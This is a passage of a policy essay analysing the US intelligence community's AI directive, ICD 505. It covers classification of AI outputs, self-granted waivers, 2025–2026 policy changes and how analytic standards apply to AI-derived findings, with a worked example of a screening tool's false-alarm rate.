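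If the chief AI officer decides that the model could not reveal the secret reports, the agency marks the answer as it would mark the same sentence written by a person, in this case as unclassified. The model must still run on a system approved for the data it handles.

The rule makes sense for a model that might leak a source's identity, but it makes the results hard to share. An analyst at another agency cleared only for Secret material could not read an arrival time that she could find in the log herself. The agency could train a second model on the log alone, but that model could not connect the ship's night stop with the informant's account. It could also leave the secret reports out of training and give the model access only to those each user may read. This would probably be the better design if the model kept nothing between users, although ICD 505 does not define when a model has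 been "exposed" to data.

The directive gives no test for "reasonable potential" and leaves it to the IC chief AI officer to develop guidelines and reconcile agencies' conflicting decisions. Without those guidelines, a cautious agency and a relaxed one could mark the same answer from the same model differently.

### Agencies grant their own waivers

The directive's greatest weakness is that each agency can excuse itself from the minimum risk practices. Suppose the agency watching the port has an AI tool that it has never tested in realistic conditions. On Monday it waives the test and uses the tool that night. On Thursday it reports the waiver to the IC chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. Under ICD 505, neither officer can cancel the waiver.

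The directive itself also does not include a test for granting a waiver or a limit on how long one lasts. The waiver power covers practices such as testing, but ICD 505 does not give agencies a similar power to waive an outright ban.

There are good reasons to let agencies act first, since the DNI does not run most of them and an urgent operation cannot always wait for another office's approval. But Haines could have let the IC officer cancel a waiver after receiving the report without slowing agencies down. As written, the main check is embarrassment, because an agency knows that two outside officials will see each waiver, and a pattern of waivers could lead the DNI or Congress to ask questions. This check works only if someone at ODNI reads the reports and has the standing to object.

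In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026), Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Feinberg, a former FBI official, criticize ODNI's directives as largely administrative and note that many simply tell agencies to write their own policies. Several parts of ICD 505 do this, including those on misuse, tool approval and inaccurate output. The registry and the three-day reports are stronger because they give people outside an agency information that it might prefer not to share.

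### Changes in 2025

ODNI soon made one change to the directive. The original text, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the IC's diversity office a role in checking compliance with non-discrimination and accessibility rules and in reducing unintended bias. After Trump's January 2025 orders against diversity programmes, ODNI removed the office from the text but kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the other officials' duty to work on unintended bias.

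In December 2025 Congress strengthened the post that Haines had created. It renamed the agencies' element leads "chief AI officers" and gave the IC chief AI officer its own statutory duties. These include setting testing standards that become stricter as the risk rises, which the DNI may assign to someone else, and setting standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them. Congress also told agency heads to track how well their AI performs, and gave the IC's chief information officer until December 18, 2026 to identify, with the chief AI officer, the AI systems that other agencies could most easily reuse.

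Beieler has left ODNI to become executive director of ARLIS. The 2025 law assigns the duties to the post he held, so they pass to whoever succeeds him.

### The end of NSM-25

Under Tulsi Gabbard, ODNI was working on a new AI framework by March 2026. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that it would cover cybersecurity and other tools, and that ODNI was also trying to align its systems and policies with the Defense Department's. CyberScoop (2026) described policy standards for AI in cyber defence as something the office had already achieved. The wider framework was still unfinished, and ODNI did not present it as a replacement for ICD 505.

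On June 5, 2026, Trump made a larger change by signing *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House said the Biden memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made agencies dependent on single vendors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

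NSPM-11 still provides for AI governance. It gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until September 3 to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. Once that policy is issued, the heads of intelligence agencies must update their own policies and then review them every year. The DNI and defence officials had until October 3 to develop a joint strategy for AI risk and submit standard testing methods for review. They also had to change their buying procedures so that staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors.

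ICD 505 probably survived the end of NSM-25. Its stated legal authority comes from statutes and an older executive order, and the instruction to update existing policies would make little sense if they had already lapsed. ODNI also still listed ICD 505 in July 2026, a month after NSPM-11, and its *IC Policies & Directives* describes the policies on the list as "active". Someone could still argue that the directive is itself "associated guidance" and lapsed with NSM-25, since Haines wrote that it advanced the memorandum's goals.

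On that evidence, ICD 505 is still in force, though ODNI is reviewing all its policies. But the directive takes its minimum practices and use restrictions from documents that Trump has rescinded, so its risk rules have lost their basis. If the IC chief AI officer had already copied those practices and restrictions into a separate IC framework, agencies could keep following that framework until someone revised it. The IC's public *AI Ethics* page has not resolved the confusion, because in July it still listed the Biden framework alongside interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies sell.

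Beieler's prediction that the rules would outlast a change of government was therefore about half right. The officer, the council and the duty to register models survived, and Congress reinforced the first two. The rules Haines borrowed from a presidential memorandum were easier to undo.

### New directors and the question of compliance

Frequent leadership changes at ODNI have made it harder to know who will enforce the directive. Bill Pulte, acting DNI after Gabbard's resignation, fired the head of the Office of Mission Integration, according to Curlee and Feinberg. ICD 505 relies on experts from that office to help address bias, and one of its senior officials advises the council. The office kept both roles after the dismissal but had less standing to perform them.

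Jay Clayton, who became DNI in July, has a much larger role in AI than Haines had. In October, Trump put him in charge of a national AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reported that the job includes broad domestic technology and economic policy. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) found mostly positive reviews of his work and described a focus on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton may now have the influence to make intelligence agencies follow common AI rules, but his task force work is about companies and leaves him less time for the agencies.

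The public knows almost nothing about whether agencies comply with ICD 505. The directive calls for registry entries, audit results, waiver reports and a yearly account from the civil liberties officer to the DNI, but it does not require anyone to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the agencies have registered or how often they have waived testing.

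## Human judgment and analytic tradecraft

ICD 505 also makes officers who use AI responsible for the intelligence judgments it helps them produce. Haines signed the directive but said little in public about the roles of people and machines in analysis, so the emphasis on human judgment comes mainly from documents issued in her name.

### What Haines said herself

Haines's most detailed work on the reliability of AI is *Building Trust Through Testing*, written with Flournoy and Chefitz and published in October 2020, before she took office. It argued that the Defense Department needed a better system for testing machine learning, because good testing would increase trust in AI and so speed up its use. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the problems it cited included the availability of data and brittleness, which means that a model works well on familiar data but fails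 when conditions change. The report was about military systems, not intelligence analysis, but ICD 505 makes a similar argument for governing AI.

At her confirmation hearing in January 2021, Haines called analytic rigour a strategic imperative and promised to turn the "technological revolution from a threat to an advantage", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021). She did not name AI in her opening statement. The senators were more worried about political pressure on analysts. Haines told Senator Susan Collins that she would publish analysis in the president's daily brief even if it contradicted the administration's views. When Senator Angus King asked what structures would protect analysts, she said it was reasonable to consider whether the ombudsman who hears their complaints had enough support.

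In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021), Haines wrote that analysts studying the origin of the coronavirus would use structured analytic techniques. These are set procedures for testing an argument, such as listing rival explanations and checking each piece of evidence against all of them.

By May 2023 senators were asking about generative AI. Haines said the agencies had begun to analyse its effects, including on intelligence work, but that "we do not yet have our hands around what the potential is". DefenseScoop's *Intelligence community working with private sector to understand impacts of generative AI* (2023) reported that many IC organisations had set up expert task forces, and that Haines was trying to connect the IC's specialists with companies.

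Her later remarks mostly treated AI as a threat. In CSIS's *Global Security Forum 2024* (2024), a conversation held that April, she mentioned generative AI only as a tool of foreign influence campaigns, which she said Russia used with more sophistication than China. The transcript has several gaps, so she may have said more. The Washington Examiner's *US spymaster cites political turmoil in NATO ally Slovakia* (2024) quoted her telling the Senate about a fake recording that showed signs of AI manipulation and appeared online two days before Slovakia's 2023 election.

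Haines spoke more readily about people. When she discussed her legacy in August 2024, she stressed the need to keep developing the workforce, according to AFCEA's *Dual-Use Technologies*. That December, at the Council on Foreign Relations, she said the IC could not solve future problems without "the right people in these jobs". She also described briefing NATO before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which many allies doubted would happen. She took a senior military analyst with her so that the allies could question the analyst directly. The story isn't about AI, but it suggests that she wanted analysis to come with someone who could defend it. She came closest to applying this to AI in the University of Virginia speech, when she expressed hope for productive "human-machine partnerships".

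### The analytic standards

The rules for defending a judgment are older than Haines's tenure. James Clapper, one of her predecessors, signed the current version of ICD 203 in January 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine standards of analytic tradecraft, the methods by which analysts source, reason about and word their judgments. These cover:

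- the quality of sources and methods
- uncertainty
- the difference between information and judgment
- alternative explanations
- relevance to the reader
- clear argument
- changes from earlier judgments
- accuracy
- visual information

Analysts who express a probability must use one of two fixed sets of terms:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
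| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood describes how probable an event is, while confidence describes how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, because readers confuse them. But the directive did not define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University.

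Each agency must regularly evaluate its reports against the standards. In 2022, following a DNI memorandum that August, ODNI amended the directive to make its ombuds independent and the head of a network of analytic ombuds across the IC. This partly answered King's question. ICD 203 does not mention AI, but it applies to every analytic product, whatever tools the analyst used.

### What ICD 505 adds

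Under section D.6 of ODNI's AI directive, personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they derive from AI. They must understand the proper use of each tool and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings. Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.

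Section D.7.c requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their personnel can meet the analytic standards in ICD 203. Under the preceding clause, agencies are to keep data traceable from a tool's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

These provisions put part of the burden on whoever builds or buys the tool, since an analyst cannot describe the evidence behind a finding if the tool doesn't show it. The wording also leaves gaps. Officers must be able to reject a finding, but D.6 does not expressly require them to check it first. The duty to notify covers "IC data", and it is unclear whether that includes a finished report to the president. ICD 505's exemption for free public tools also applies to D.6, so the directive would not require an analyst to label a free chatbot's summary of press reports, though ICD 203 would still require her to describe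 her sources and methods.

Agencies will find D.6 harder to avoid than the directive's risk practices, because their power to grant waivers does not cover personal accountability. D.6's content also does not depend on NSM-25, which has been rescinded.

### Testing an AI-derived finding

Suppose an agency's AI tool compares port calls with past smuggling cases and gives the *Halden Star*'s night stop on 4 March a score of 87 out of 100. An analyst drafts the sentence "The *Halden Star* very likely transferred weapons during its night stop", and a colleague checks it against ICD 203.

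The colleague starts with the sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the companion directive, calls for source descriptors and strongly encourages a summary of how good the sourcing is overall. The analyst has listed the port log, satellite positions and the AI tool as three sources. But the tool's score came from the log and the positions, so she has counted the same evidence twice.

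She then traces the score back to its inputs and finds that software had misread the log's date as April 3. The log therefore disagreed with the satellite positions, and the tool treated the mismatch as a sign that the ship was hiding its movements. If the tool had shown only the number 87, she would probably have missed the error, and she could have described the source only as "an AI model", which would tell a reader almost nothing about its quality.

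With the date corrected, the tool still flags the stop, now with a score of 81. A score is not necessarily a probability, so 81 may not belong in the 80–95% band for "very likely". Suppose tests show that the tool catches 90% of covert transfers and wrongly flags 5% of innocent stops, and that one night stop in 100 involves a covert transfer. Out of 10,000 stops, the tool would flag 90 of the 100 real transfers and 495 of the 9,900 innocent stops. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be correct.

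Based on the flag alone, a transfer is "very unlikely" in ICD 203's terms. The flag is still useful because it raises the probability from 1% to 15%, which gives the agency a reason to look further. But the analyst can soundly turn the tool's score into one of the permitted terms only if someone has measured the tool's error rates and has a reasonable estimate of how common transfers are.

ICD 203 also requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives. The ship might have had engine trouble or a sick crew member, but a tool built to recognise smuggling does not check for either. The log records that the ship unloaded nothing, and the analyst must report that contrary evidence even if she suspects someone falsified the log. A chatbot could help her list more explanations. It would be less reliable for explaining why the first tool flagged the ship, because its answer could be plausible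 but unrelated to the tool's actual calculation.

A version that meets these standards might read: "An AI screening tool flagged the stop, but most of its flags are false alarms, and the port log records no unloading. A covert transfer is very unlikely. Satellite images of trucks on the quay before dawn would make it more likely." The analyst would explain her confidence in a separate sentence.

An opaque tool could cause trouble again if the supplier later updates the model and the score falls to 40. The analyst may then want to change her judgment although no new intelligence has arrived. ICD 203 requires her to explain what new information or reasoning led to the change, and the supplier's update is a weak explanation.

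Linda Weissgold, a 37-year CIA veteran, made the same point. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that she had briefed President George W. Bush and could not imagine answering his questions with "the black box just told me so". She thought generative AI could be a helpful analytical tool but would never replace human analysts.

### Objections to relying on human review

Human review can become a formality. If a tool is right 98 times out of 100, its users have little reason to keep looking closely, and an officer may approve the two errors. Holding that officer accountable gives her a reason to be careful, but not more time or better evidence. Agencies could plant known errors to see how many reviewers catch, or track how often reviewers reject a finding. If a team rejected nothing for six months, either the tool was excellent or the team was not really checking its output. ICD 505 does not require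 such checks, but agencies could add them to the evaluations that ICD 203 already requires.

Fluent AI text may also weaken an analyst's reasoning, because polished prose can hide gaps in an argument that are often easy to see in a rough draft. An analyst who starts from a finished text may improve its sentences without asking whether the conclusion follows. The risk is greater for junior analysts, who learn the job partly by sorting evidence and writing first drafts. If AI does that work for ten years, the agencies could run short of senior people able to challenge the AI's conclusions.

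AI might, however, leave junior analysts more time to think. Weissgold said it was already helping analysts find relevant information in "mountains of irrelevant data", which few people learn much from reading. This works only if managers use the time saved for analysis rather than more reports. ICD 203 now requires annual training in analytic standards, and ICD 505 requires training in AI skills, but neither guarantees that analysts will get practice. Managers could require junior analysts to write down their own judgment before they see the AI's output. This would slow the analysts down, but they would learn more from comparing the two.

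Speed is the hardest objection to answer, because timeliness is itself one of the analytic standards. Haines told the Council on Foreign Relations that even extraordinary intelligence was "completely irrelevant" unless it reached someone who could use it in time. But ICD 203 lets analysts apply the standards to suit a report's purpose and deadline. An urgent warning could go out after a brief check, with a clear statement that AI produced it and that nobody has confirmed it, while a judgment about a government's plans for the next five years can wait another day. The rule therefore allows faster review for some reports, though agencies still have to decide in advance which ones qualify.

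### The CIA's plans in 2026

ICD 505 leaves considerable room for automation, and the CIA has begun to use that room. In April 2025, its AI chief, Lakshmi Raman, told an audience that the agency understood "when it's important to have a human in the loop", according to The Washington Times (2025). The word "when" implies that a person doesn't have to take part in every step. ICD 505 is compatible with that view because it holds people accountable for the results without requiring them to do all the work.

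In June 2025, Gabbard, as DNI, also praised the use of AI to scan records related to the Kennedy assassinations for material that should stay classified, which people had previously done page by page, Newsday reported. Under D.6, officials would still be responsible for what they released.

In 2026 the CIA produced its first intelligence report written entirely by AI. ICD 505 does not forbid this. The report would comply with the directive if an officer could check its evidence, had the authority to reject it and took responsibility for its conclusions, and if the CIA told readers how it was made or had a valid reason not to. Issuing it without an analyst who could explain its reasoning would be hard to reconcile with ICD 203, even if every sentence were true.

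The agency's planned AI "co-workers" fit within the 2025 rule more easily than the rest of its programme, because an assistant that finds documents, drafts paragraphs or looks for missing alternatives leaves the judgment with the analyst. The name is slightly misleading, however, since an analyst cannot share responsibility with software as they can with a human colleague.

The CIA also forecasts that officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This would strain the rule most. Suppose an officer manages ten agents and each produces 20 findings a day. Checking them all in an eight-hour day would leave her less than two and a half minutes for each. The agents may also use one another's findings and treat guesses as evidence. She could remain formally accountable while losing any practical ability to challenge the results. To preserve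 that ability, the CIA would need to record each step the agents take and either limit the number of findings that reach her or let her check a sample of the low-risk ones and review the important ones in full.

John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has argued for accepting risk. He has a point, because an agency that refuses to use AI until it is perfect may miss threats that an imperfect tool would have found. ICD 505 allows some of this risk through its waivers. Ratcliffe's position is consistent with D.6 if the CIA is accepting that a tool will sometimes be wrong, but it would conflict with D.6 if the agency used tools whose findings its officers could not challenge.
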